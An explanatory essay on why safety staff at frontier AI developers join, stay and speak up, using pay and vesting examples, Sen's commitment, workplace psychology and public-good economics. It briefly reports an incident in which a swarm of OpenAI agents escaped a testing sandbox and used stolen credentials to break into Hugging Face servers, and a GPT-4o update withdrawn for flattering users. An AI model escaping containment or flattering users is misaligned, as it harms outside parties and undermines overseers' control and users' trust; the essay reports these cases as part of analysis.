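# What motivates and retains safety-critical staff at AI developers

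## Who the safety staff are and which choices need explaining

Safety-critical staff at AI developers are employees whose job is to find, measure, reduce or report serious dangers from their employer's models. Most of them work at frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind and Meta. Their employer pays them to look for reasons to hold a product back, while paying far more of their colleagues to release it. When they do the job well, most of the benefit goes to people outside the company, who pay nothing for it.

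Both economics and psychology can help answer whether money and career prospects explain why people take safety-critical jobs, stay in them and speak up in them. A developer that is wrong about why its safety staff stay may spend a great deal on pay and still lose them.

### The work

Alignment researchers try to make a model do what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. In one project, for example, OpenAI trains AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) to report their own misbehaviour. OpenAI described the project in its survey answers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute has outside experts grade AI companies on safety.

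Other staff evaluate dangerous capabilities, meaning what a model could do if misused. Anyone can download and modify the parameters of OpenAI's gpt-oss, so testing only the released version could miss what a modified version can do. Staff therefore trained it further on biological and cyber tasks to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it.

Work on safeguards against misuse is closer to ordinary product engineering. The Safety Center at Z.ai, a Chinese developer, builds classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and works on blocking jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. These jobs are not strictly separate. Andrea Vallone led OpenAI's research on how a model should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental distress, which sounds like safeguards work, but she joined an alignment team when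 she moved to Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*.

Security staff protect models from theft and, increasingly, protect outside computers from the models. A typical task is building and testing a sandbox, a computing environment where a model can run without reaching the outside world. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists sandboxing as the protection for the research stage. Business Standard's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over alleged breach of trust* (2026) recounts a sandboxing failure that OpenAI had disclosed that July, in which a swarm of its agents got out of a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development.

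Someone then has to put the results together and say whether the model can be released. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, until he resigned in 2026. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes his statement. The people who write such reports don't necessarily make the final decision. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that advises on these questions, and found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. So at these two companies, an employee who thinks a release is unsafe can argue against it but may well be overruled. Companies can also reverse a release, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after finding that it flattered users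 too much.

### How many people do it

Nobody outside the companies knows how many people work on their safety teams. In its survey, the institute asked each developer roughly how many technical staff its safety teams had. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers, and Z.ai answered "10+".

The best recent estimate is that a little over 3 per cent of employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work on safety. It comes from Olson (2026), a March Bloomberg column titled *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (reprinted in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*). The companies declined to give Olson figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The firm identified 373 people working on safety, out of more than 11,000 employees.

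That figure could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included temporary fellows and people who took part in bug bounties (schemes that reward those who find flaws), and many readers would not call either group staff. But a search of public profiles misses anyone with an uninformative job title and no public record of their work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, and again declined to supply their own. Anthropic's objection to its figure of 119 deserves some weight because it concerns the definition of safety staff. The company said that it spreads safety work across its main teams instead of keeping it in one.

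A narrower count shows how much the definition matters. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts technical safety staff at 40 for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind, 15 for OpenAI and 5 for Meta. The first three total 85, whereas Glass.ai counts 373 for the same three companies plus xAI, where the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The post is about half a year older than the column, but its estimated growth rate for the field, 21 per cent a year, would add only about nine people to the 85 in that time. Nearly all of the gap must come from differences in who counts as safety staff and how thoroughly they were searched for. The post's author visited organisations' websites and made estimates. Commenters objected that many people do safety work without the label, and the author agreed that the count leaves out researchers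 who split their time.

The broad group, then, probably numbers roughly a few hundred people, with closer to a hundred specializing in technical safety research. With so few people, a handful of individual decisions can change a company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that the company once had about 30 people working on the safety of future, more general systems and that about 16 remained by August 2024. This is one former employee's count and covers only one kind of safety work, but losing about 14 people would be a minor change at most firms of OpenAI's size.

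### Salary and shares

Safety staff, like other technical staff at these companies, typically get a salary and a grant of shares in their employer. They do not own the shares on the day the company grants them.

Vesting is the schedule by which granted shares become the employee's own. Technology companies commonly use a four-year schedule with a one-year cliff, meaning that no shares vest until the end of the first year. Suppose a new evaluator receives 4,800 shares when the price is $50, a grant worth $240,000. If she leaves after eleven months, she keeps none. At twelve months 1,200 shares vest, followed by 100 a month until the end of the fourth year.

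Suppose that after thirty months the price has tripled to $150. She owns 3,000 shares and will get the other 1,800 only if she stays for the remaining eighteen months. Those 1,800 are now worth $270,000, more than the whole grant was worth at the start. The shares she receives each year were worth $60,000 at the old price and are worth $180,000 at the new one, though her employer has not raised her pay. Both amounts would shrink if the price fell. Many employers also add new grants over time, each with its own schedule, so a long-serving employee nearly always has something left to vest. Some grants are options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed now, and these are worth exercising only if the price goes up.

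Staff who own vested shares cannot always sell them. Employees of Meta and of Google, whose parent company is listed, can sell theirs on the stock exchange. Shares in an unlisted company have no such market, and the company usually restricts private sales. It can instead run a sale itself, often called a tender offer, in which it finds investors to buy the shares or buys them back itself. It sets the price, opens the sale for a few weeks, and limits how much each person may sell. If the evaluator's employer lets her sell a fifth of her vested shares, she gets $90,000 before tax for 600 of them. She keeps the other 2,400, which are worth $360,000 if the price holds until the next sale or a stock market listing. The company decides when to hold a sale and who may take part, which gives it some control over when its staff can turn their shares into cash.

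*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for talent in 2025 pushed pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, with perks that include favourable vesting schedules. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that some researchers want shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before a possible listing. Both articles cover star researchers in general and neither separates out safety staff, so they are not evidence that a typical evaluator has a similar contract.

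### Three choices and the rival explanations

The first choice is whether to join a developer's safety staff. Someone who can do safety research at a frontier developer usually has other options, such as making models more powerful at the same company or studying their dangers at a university or nonprofit.

The next choice is whether to stay. People who leave a team or a developer may continue safety work elsewhere, so a resignation can reflect dissatisfaction with the employer rather than the work. Vallone left OpenAI and went on doing safety work for a competitor. After OpenAI dissolved a safety team in 2024, some of the people who stayed at the company moved to other teams and, Kokotajlo said, continued with similar projects.

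The last choice is whether to report a danger. An employee may tell a manager, the board, an outside evaluator, a government or the public. Whistleblowing covers such disclosures to anyone who can act on them. The person who reports bears the risk, while any benefit is spread over many others.

Money, career prospects and legal consequences are enough to explain all three choices, according to the incentives-only account. If a researcher accepts lower pay to work on safety, its defenders will look for a later return, such as shares that may multiply in value or a reputation that the next employer will pay for.

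A rival account adds intrinsic motivation. On this account, some people find the work, or the good it does, rewarding in itself and will accept lower pay to do it. They are still choosing what they like best, so we would expect them to lose interest when the work stops feeling worthwhile, regardless of pay.

Another rival explanation adds commitment, which means acting on a principle or promise even when another option would, in the person's own judgment, leave them better off. A report of danger from an employee who expected to lose money and get no satisfaction from making it would be strong evidence of commitment.

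A single act often fits all of these accounts. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, said he resigned from OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly and partly because he wanted to speak more freely about the industry. The first reason fits an explanation based on principle. He now leads a research nonprofit that studies the future of AI, which could suggest a career calculation, although nothing in his testimony suggests that this was why he left. Telling the accounts apart requires cases, preferably many, in which they predict different behaviour.

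### What the evidence can bear

AI developers have too few safety staff for them to show up in published retention figures, which cover whole companies or all engineers. The experiments that vary pay and observe how people respond were done in other occupations, so applying their results here requires arguing that the jobs are similar enough. Much of the remaining evidence is testimony.

Testimony from leavers has a selection problem, because people who leave on principle are more likely to explain themselves in public. In an invented example, 100 safety staff leave, 20 of them on principle and 80 for a better offer, a new city or exhaustion. If half of the first group and one in twenty of the second explain themselves in public, ten of the fourteen statements will be principled. A reader would conclude that about 70 per cent of departures were protests when the true share was 20 per cent.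 The same bias surely exists in practice, since a letter of protest makes the news and a move for a shorter commute does not. People who had doubts but stayed are even harder to see. Even Kokotajlo, a well-placed insider, told Goldman that he could not speak to the reasoning behind all the departures he had counted, and only suspected that it matched his own.

AI companies and the staff who leave them also have an interest in how their motives look. An OpenAI investor told Curi that the heads of AI companies must put safety first and embrace regulation if they want to keep their top researchers. If that is right, a reputation for caring about safety helps a company recruit and keep researchers, so it has a reason to cultivate one whether or not it is deserved. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raises a similar question about what the companies stand to gain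 from warning that their own systems could endanger humanity. People who leave can benefit too, because saying they resigned on principle makes a better impression on journalists, funders and future employers than saying they were tired. These incentives don't make anyone insincere, but they are a reason to give more weight to what people gave up than to what they say about their motives.

Former staff and AI companies can flatly contradict each other. Boston 25 News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* reports that at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a reckless culture at those firms, while representatives of the same companies and of Meta stressed their focus on safety. In the same month OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Balesni said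 he believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak said the reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator of AI models that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that talking to METR was his job. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reports that the company's research leaders replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, that the breach went beyond what their public letter described, and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The research leaders gave no details of the breach and said they generally keep employment matters private.

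## Incentives, intrinsic motivation and commitment told apart

Whether incentives explain what safety staff do depends partly on what counts as an incentive. Two people who agree on every fact about a researcher's resignation can still disagree about whether an incentive caused it if one counts a clear conscience as an incentive and the other does not.

### Three versions of the incentives account

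The narrow version, the incentives-only account, allows only money, career prospects and legal penalties as motives. On this account, an employee who keeps quiet about a danger does so because the company could fire or sue her. Francis Edgeworth, a founder of mathematical economics, wrote in 1881 that "every agent is actuated only by self-interest". *Rational Fools* (Sen 1977) points out that Edgeworth did not believe this of people in general, but thought it close enough to the truth in war and in contract.

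A job is a contract, so narrow self-interest is the first explanation to try. But Sen noticed that Edgeworth, in defending that explanation, argued only against the idea that people pursue the good of everyone. This left out the groups in between, such as families, friends, colleagues and social classes. A researcher who turns down a better-paid job because her team would be short-handed is acting for one of these groups.

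The wide version adds status, computing resources, good colleagues and influence. An employer can grant or withdraw these, and some researchers may care about them more than about salary. An outsider can check, at least roughly, how much computing a team gets and whether its head reports to the chief executive, so the wide version can turn out to be wrong. Influence is a perk of the job when someone simply enjoys being consulted. But someone may also want a say over releases because she fears what a bad release would do to people outside the company. That motive is about the outcome, and counting it as an incentive comes close to accepting the universal version.

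The universal version counts anything a person cares about as an incentive. On this account, a researcher who resigns on principle cared more about the principle than the pay, and one who stays cared more about the pay. Because the account fits either choice, it can't be used to predict what a researcher will do.

Sen shows how economists arrive at this position. When someone chooses x over an available y, they conclude that she has revealed a preference for x. They then define her utility as a number that is higher for whatever she prefers, so she can hardly fail to maximise it, whether she is "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist". Sen calls this definitional egoism and finds the resulting theory "remarkably mute".

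Paul Samuelson, the economist who developed the approach, replied that the theory does rule out inconsistency. Someone who takes x over y and then, offered the same pair, takes y over x has no stable preference for the theory to describe. Sen accepts part of this reply but argues that inconsistency is hard to detect. People like variety, so a single choice is the wrong thing to look at, and once time has passed nobody can tell an inconsistency from a change of taste. Detecting inconsistency is even harder with safety staff, because hardly anyone faces the same decision about the same job twice. A researcher who stays in March and leaves in September may have changed her mind, or she may be responding to changes at the company.

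The universal version is compatible with any resignation at any company, so although it isn't exactly false, it gives a developer no guidance on how to keep its safety staff.

### The choice as a sum

The differences are easier to see with a simple sum. Suppose an employee scores each option open to her as

U = P + C + E + V − M

and takes the one with the highest U. P is pay, including shares, less any fines or legal costs she expects. C is career value, meaning what the option adds to her later prospects. E is her enjoyment of the task itself. V is the value she places on what the work does for other people. M is moral cost, the weight she gives to the fact that an option would break a promise or a principle. Each term is in dollars a year, so a term of $20,000 is one for which she would give up $20,000 of pay.

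A hypothetical evaluator can stay on a safety team or move to a product team that pays $60,000 more. She has promised her colleagues that she will keep working on a series of tests until the end of the year, so moving now would break that promise.

| Term (thousands of dollars a year) | Stay on safety team | Move to product team |
|---|---|---|
| Pay (P) | 300 | 360 |
| Career value (C) | 20 | 30 |
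| Enjoyment of the task (E) | 50 | 30 |
| Value placed on the outcome (V) | 40 | 0 |
| Moral cost (M) | 0 | 15 |
| Total (U) | 410 | 405 |

The narrow version counts only P and C. Those come to $320,000 for staying and $390,000 for moving, so it predicts that she will move. An account that includes intrinsic motivation also counts E and V, which brings the totals to $410,000 and $420,000. It still predicts that she will move, but the difference is only $10,000. An account can predict that she will stay only if it counts M too.

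The wide version allows P and a broader C that includes status, computing resources, colleagues and influence. If the safety team had far more prestige than the product team, a defender could add $75,000 to the career value of staying, and the wide version would then predict that she stays. That would be a fair explanation if there were separate evidence of the prestige, such as other people competing to join the team. Otherwise, the defender has only chosen the number to fit her decision. The universal version always works this way, because it allows every term and its defenders infer the size of each from what the person did.

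The sum treats the terms as independent, but they may not be. For example, a pay rise could change how much someone enjoys her work, and psychologists have tested this experimentally.

### What psychologists mean by intrinsic

Intrinsic motivation, in the broad sense used so far, covers both E and V. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, whose work made the term standard, define it differently.

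Deci's early work responded to behaviourism, which explained what people and animals do by external rewards. According to *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019), an account of his 1971 paper, behaviourists had trouble explaining play and exploration, which seemed to occur without such rewards. The reward appeared to lie in the behaviour itself, so psychologists came to call behaviour intrinsically motivated when people do it out of interest, enjoyment or curiosity. Extrinsic motivation applies when someone acts "in order to attain some separable outcome", a definition by Ryan and Deci quoted in Simply Psychology's *Extrinsic vs. Intrinsic Motivation*.

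By that definition, a researcher who is absorbed in working out why a model misbehaves is intrinsically motivated. A colleague who finds the same work tedious, but does it because it might prevent a disaster, is extrinsically motivated, since preventing the disaster is separate from the activity. The definition seems to group her with someone who does the work for the salary.

Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, avoid this result by arguing that extrinsic motivation varies in how far it is the person's own, from being controlled by others through rewards and penalties to governing oneself. Near the self-governed end are identified regulation, where the person accepts the goal as worthwhile, and integrated regulation, where the goal also fits with the rest of what she values. Simply Psychology places acting for a purpose close to these two and describes the boundary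 with intrinsic motivation as porous.

On Deci and Ryan's definition, only E is intrinsic. V is an extrinsic motive that the person has made her own, so the experimental results may not apply to it. If paying people makes them enjoy a puzzle less, it doesn't follow that paying them makes them worry less about a pandemic. The two motives also lead to different jobs. Someone who works for the pleasure of hard problems could be just as happy making models more powerful, but someone who works to prevent harm would need to believe that the new job prevented some.

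### Sen on choosing against one's own welfare

Enjoying the work and caring about its results can both improve a person's own life. Sen asked whether people ever act for others when doing so does not improve their own lives, and he distinguished two motives that economists had tended to treat as one.

Sen defines sympathy as concern for others that directly affects one's own welfare. His example, which Peacock (2019) quotes in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, is a person who feels sick at the knowledge that others are being tortured. If she acts to stop the torture, she also relieves her own distress, so Sen regards action based on sympathy as egoistic in an important sense. Commitment is choosing an option that one believes will leave one worse off than another available option.

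The word "believes" matters when judging the commitment of people who left AI companies. If an employee resigns a month before the share price triples, the money she loses is not evidence of commitment, because she did not expect to lose it.

Sen's distinction applies to the evaluator who stayed to finish her tests. Suppose she would actually feel all $40,000 of V as satisfaction, and would feel the moral cost of moving as guilt. Staying is then better for her, $410,000 against $405,000, and she gives nothing up. But if she knows she would forget the whole thing within a week, so that guilt would not be a significant cost, moving would leave her better off, $420,000 against $410,000. Staying anyway because she gave her word would be commitment.

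Sen's second, more inclusive definition of commitment covers someone who does her duty and also gains by it. She acted from commitment if she would have made the same choice even had she expected it not to be the best one for her. Peacock concludes that commitment depends on a person's reason for acting, whatever effect she expects on her own welfare. A well-paid researcher can therefore be committed. Low pay doesn't prove commitment, since a researcher may have had no better offer, but sacrifice is still useful evidence because it makes self-interest a less likely explanation.

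Commitment does not always favour safety. In the closing pages of *Rational Fools*, Sen attributes much of it to loyalty to groups such as a class or a community, and adds that people are not "excessively noble" just because they are not egoists. An employee who hides a failed test to protect her team, at some risk to her own career, is acting from commitment in Sen's sense.

One reply is that commitment is just another preference. An evaluator who keeps her word prefers keeping it, and an economist can include that preference in the evaluator's utility function alongside her preference for money. Hausman (2005), in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, defends a version of this view. He agrees with Sen that economists should not define preferences by choices, but he argues for a single notion of preference, together with an analysis of the factors that determine it, rather than the several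 notions Sen wanted.

Sen proposed a richer structure that includes meta-rankings, or rankings of rankings. An employee can rank her options by her own comfort, rank them again by what she has promised, and then judge which ranking she would rather live by. If she stays silent for the money but wishes she were the sort of person who spoke up, her choice alone does not reveal her meta-ranking.

Hausman's single preference is probably enough to explain what staff do. The sum above has that form, since it gives one score and includes moral cost as a separate term, M. Calling M a preference does no harm as long as nobody infers its size from the choice. M is worth keeping separate because promises and salaries respond to different things. A bonus for staying silent doesn't change what someone has promised, but the person she made the promise to can release her from it without any payment. The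 evaluator would have broken her word if offered $70,000 more instead of $60,000, but other people treat a promise as ruling an option out. The sum fits them badly, because it can represent them only by making M larger than any offer they could receive.

### Commitment to an employer

Researchers who study the workplace use "commitment" to mean whatever ties a person to an organisation. In 1991 the psychologists John Meyer and Natalie Allen divided it into three kinds. Affective commitment is emotional attachment to the organisation. Continuance commitment is a need to stay because one would lose too much by leaving or has nowhere else to go. Normative commitment is a feeling that one ought to stay.

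Continuance commitment is a form of incentive and belongs mostly in P and C. Affective commitment is closer to enjoyment, although the person may like the company and her colleagues more than the task. Normative commitment is closest to Sen's idea, but the obligation is to the employer. A researcher who feels obliged to the public could resign or report her employer to a regulator for that reason, and she might appear uncommitted on Meyer and Allen's questionnaire.

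The division holds up reasonably well. *Further Assessments of Three-Component Model of Organizational Commitment* tested it on the answers of 2,301 nurses and generally found the three kinds, despite large errors in some of the questions. One person can have all three at once. Meyer and colleagues pooled the results of many earlier studies in a 2002 meta-analysis. According to QIC-WD's *Organizational Commitment*, a guide from a US centre that studies the child welfare workforce, the meta-analysis found that people who feel attached to an organisation also tend to feel obliged to it, while how much they would lose by leaving is only modestly related to either feeling. A developer that uses unvested shares to make leaving expensive therefore can't assume that its staff are becoming more attached to it.

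Meyer and colleagues also found that all three kinds of commitment go with lower turnover. The links with actual departures were weak, and weakest for commitment based on what a person would lose by leaving. This suggests that vesting schedules may do little to retain people. But few of the workers in such studies are likely to have had hundreds of thousands of dollars depending on a vesting date, so the pooled figure may understate how much shares help retain staff at an AI company.

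*Organizational Commitment and Turnover*, another meta-analysis, found that among younger employees, commitment was more strongly correlated with leaving when researchers had measured it shortly before the departure. The pattern did not appear when the study grouped people by years in the job instead of age. The most likely reason for the result among younger employees is that their feelings about an employer change quickly. If so, a developer with a young safety team will learn little from last year's staff survey about who is about to leave.

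### Four invented employees

The definitions are useful only if they can distinguish between people whose behaviour looks the same from outside. Maya, Leon and Ruth all work on safety at the same developer and have all turned down offers from elsewhere. Owen also works there and has just reported the company to a regulator.

Maya has $270,000 in shares due to vest over the next eighteen months. She would leave tomorrow if a rival offered to replace their value, and she would also leave if the share price collapsed or once the last shares vested. The financial incentive fully explains why she stays. In Meyer and Allen's terms, she has continuance commitment and possibly no other kind.

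Leon stays because the problems are interesting. He wouldn't leave for moderately higher pay, but he would leave if his manager moved him to writing compliance reports, or if a university could offer the same problems and enough computing to work on them. He would also transfer to the team that makes models more powerful if its problems were more interesting. A defender of the wide version might say that incentives keep him, because he is really there for the computing resources. If he turned down dull work with the same resources, that would show the problems keep him there.

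Ruth finds the job tiring but stays because she thinks her successor would be less careful. Suppose she puts the chance of a serious failure at 2 per cent if she stays and 3 per cent if she leaves. She could leave with a clear conscience if the company found someone as careful as she is. She would also have no reason to stay if executives began to overrule her every time, because the risk would then be 3 per cent whoever had the job. More pay wouldn't change the one-point difference she stays for, though it might make the strain easier to bear.

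It is less obvious whether Ruth acts from sympathy or commitment. Peacock notes that sympathy, as Sen defines it, depends on knowing how others are faring. So one could ask whether Ruth would still stay if she knew she would never find out what happened after she left. If so, she is probably not staying only for her own peace of mind.

Owen promised a colleague that he would go to the regulator if the company released a model that had failed a certain test. The company has now released one, and he has reported it. The report was confidential, so it gains him no reputation, and he expects the company to identify and dismiss him, which would lose him $400,000 in pay and shares. He thinks the regulator will probably do nothing. He doesn't expect to feel good about reporting it, and he knows he would soon have got over any guilt at keeping quiet.

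P and C are heavily negative for Owen, and E and V are close to zero, so only M can explain why he reports. A $100,000 reward for reporting would still leave him $300,000 worse off, so the narrow version would predict that he stays silent. With a $500,000 reward, it would predict that he reports. Owen reports in both cases, and also with no reward. He would act differently if his colleague released him from the promise, if he learned that the test had been faulty, or if he came to think that another duty mattered more.

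Cases as clear-cut as Owen's are rare. Most people who report a danger hope it will do some good, and some will be admired for it if their names come out. Real employees also have several motives at once. Someone like Ruth may well have shares vesting too, and she might not know which reason alone would be enough to keep her.

### Where the accounts make different predictions

Because staff have mixed motives, the best evidence comes from events that change one motive and leave the others roughly the same. A share sale that makes employees rich comes close, because another $100,000 then matters much less to them while their work stays the same. But wealth also makes it easier to act on principle, so a protest by someone who has just sold $10 million of shares is weaker evidence of commitment than the same protest by a colleague who depends on their salary.

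It is harder to tell why people leave after the company breaks a promise. If the company had promised its safety team computing resources and then withheld them, people might leave because they had lost a perk, because their work had become frustrating, or because they would not work for a company that breaks its word. These reasons would be easier to separate if breaking the promise did not harm staff personally, as with a promise to publish test results before each release.

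When a developer introduces a reward for reporting, the relevant employees are those who had kept quiet. If reports increase, the personal downsides of reporting had been holding some employees back. The increase would not show that people who had already reported without a reward were motivated by money.

The table shows how each account predicts a group of safety staff will tend to behave if other conditions stay the same. The universal version has no column because it fits any result.

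| Event | Narrow incentives | Wide incentives | Intrinsic motivation | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay rise for safety staff | Fewer leave | Fewer leave, unless the team loses status or resources | Little change if pay was already comfortable | Little change among people keeping an undertaking |
| Sudden wealth from selling shares | More leave, unless they have much more to vest | People with standing and influence stay | People stay while the work feels worthwhile | People stay until they have done what they undertook to do |
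| Broken company promise on safety | No change, unless pay or prospects suffer | No change, unless the team loses status, resources or influence | People leave if the work becomes duller or does less good | Some protest or leave, even at a loss |
| Reward for reporting a danger | Reports rise once the reward exceeds the expected loss | Reports rise once the reward also makes up for lost standing | Reports rise among people who care about the outcome but could not afford to act | Committed people report with or without it |

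## Safety as a public good

Developers have commercial reasons to pay for some safety work, but much of its benefit is a public good, which companies tend to supply too little of. It therefore matters more whether safety staff care about anything beyond their pay.

A public good is non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep others from enjoying it, and non-rival, meaning that one person's enjoyment leaves just as much for everyone else. A flood barrier is a public good because it protects every house behind it, including those whose owners refused to pay, and protecting one house does not reduce the protection of the others. Each owner would therefore like the neighbours to pay for it, which is known as the free-rider problem.

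### Which parts of the work qualify

A method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users is non-rival, because any number of developers can use it at once. It becomes non-excludable only if the discoverer publishes it, and competition gives developers a reason to keep it secret. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing tends to promote secrecy and would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Publishing still benefits the developer somewhat, since it can keep using the method on its own models and the paper may help it recruit.

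A safeguard in one company's product is partly a private good. For example, a classifier that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks gives paying customers a product that is less likely to cause them trouble, and the company can exclude anyone who doesn't pay. It also protects the people whose computers the attackers would have broken into, who may never have heard of the company. The developer benefits too when a safeguard prevents failures. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* lists the consequences a safety failure can have for the developer, including legal liability, tighter regulation and the loss of business customers' trust.

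When a developer prevents a serious incident, some of these savings also reach its competitors. KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to file before selling shares to the public, warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation.

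Restraint in a race is much closer to a pure public good. If one developer delays a model because it might be dangerous, everyone shares the reduction in risk, but that developer may lose customers to rivals. Delay is expensive in this industry. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

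Preventing a catastrophe has both properties in full. No company could protect only its subscribers from a pandemic or from a model that escaped human control. A company that prevented either would benefit its owners and staff, but also billions of people who pay it nothing.

### What one hire is worth, and to whom

Suppose that hiring one more safety researcher costs $1 million a year. Her work is worth a total of $2 million to five developers, shared equally, and another $1 million to everyone else. The total benefit is three times the cost, but each developer's share is only $0.4 million. Any developer that hired her would lose $0.6 million, so none hires her.

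The five could split the cost, each paying $0.2 million for a benefit of $0.4 million. But if one dropped out, the other four would still gain by paying $0.25 million each, and the dropout would get its $0.4 million for free. A second could then do the same, leaving three to pay about $0.33 million each. The deal would collapse only if a third dropped out, because the remaining two would have to pay $0.5 million each. Even if the agreement held, the five would not count the $1 million that goes to everyone else, so they would turn down a researcher who cost $2.5 million, although the total benefit would still exceed the cost.

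Suppose the researcher also brings her own employer $0.7 million that the other four do not share, perhaps because her tests prevent incidents that would have driven customers away. The employer's total return is $1.1 million, so it hires her without any agreement. It would hire her as long as the unshared amount was above $0.6 million.

This explains why profit-seeking developers employ safety staff at all, and why they may employ too few. The first hires probably catch the most obvious faults, so later hires may bring the company less. If a second researcher's private return were only $0.5 million, the company would get back $0.9 million in all on the $1 million it spent on her. It would therefore stop at one researcher, even though the second would have been worth $3.5 million in total.

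### Does safety sell?

The private return on safety could be large. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that Anthropic has tried to get AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a race to the top. In a September draft of its prospectus, the company said it believed the market would reward safe and trustworthy systems, according to *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS.

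*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models developers that share a market in proportion to their speed. Those that skip precautions are faster, but with some probability they are found out, customers reject their products, and they earn nothing. Suppose skipping precautions doubles a developer's speed. Against one careful rival, its share rises from a half to two-thirds. If the chance of exposure is p, its expected share is (1 − p) × 2/3, which is less than a half whenever p is above 25 per cent. Ignoring the cost of precautions, a careless developer then does worse than a careful one.

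AI developers can sell reliability more easily than protection from rare catastrophes, partly because customers can check reliability for themselves. A business can learn within weeks whether a model leaks confidential data or deletes files it was told to keep. It has no practical way to tell that one developer has cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from two in a thousand to one in a thousand. It would also gain little by paying extra for that reduction, since it would enjoy the same protection if it bought from another developer.

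Legal liability doesn't fully solve this, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could cause a catastrophe costing $20 trillion. A precaution that lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000 is worth $200 million to society but only $10 million to the company's owners. Insurance might not make up the difference, since Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

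Investors have little reason to demand the missing protection either. The blogger thezvi remarks that Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically if AI kills everyone. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. That is to be expected in a document written for investors, but it means a long list of risks in a prospectus is weak evidence that the company will bear the public's losses.

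Reliability and protection from catastrophe overlap. A sandbox that stops today's agents from breaking into other companies' computers may also help contain a more dangerous model later, and customers and courts give developers good reasons to build it. The commercial case is weakest for research on dangers that no current product poses. Dagens PS reports that the draft prospectus described safety work as resource-intensive, with an unclear return.

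### The total, the best and the weakest

In the hiring example, each researcher adds to a common total. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that some public goods depend instead on the best single contribution, and others on the weakest. For the weakest-link case, he imagined a low-lying island where each citizen builds the sea wall along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the others are. His example of a best-shot good was defence against an incoming missile, where one accurate interceptor is enough.

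Suppose five developers score 9, 9, 8, 8 and 2 out of 10 for protecting their models against theft, and criminals need to steal only one model. The public's protection is then 2. A security engineer who raised a 9 to a 10 would not improve it, but one who raised the 2 to a 3 would improve it for everybody. If protection depended on the highest score, as with a best-shot good, only the first engineer would make a difference. If it depended on the total, they would be equally useful.

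Alignment research looks like a best-shot good, because one team that finds a good method and publishes it can help everyone. But the method protects the public only if every developer whose models could cause a catastrophe uses it, so its adoption is a weakest-link problem. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar measures, leaving risks that its own approach cannot fully mitigate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

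The incentive to free-ride also differs between the three. With a best-shot good, each developer can hope that another will make the discovery. Hirshleifer argued that free-riding is less of a problem with a weakest-link good, because anyone who lets their wall fall below the rest floods themselves too. But his islanders were much alike, whereas a developer that scores 2 may care less about theft than the others do, or have less money to prevent it.

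This matters to a safety researcher who chooses an employer based on how much good she can do there. If safety is a weakest-link good, she could do the most good at the most careless developer, but that developer is also the least likely to create the job or to listen to her once she has it.

### Racing

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which caution slows teams down. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster. If there is a disaster, everyone gets nothing. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much the teams mind losing to one another.

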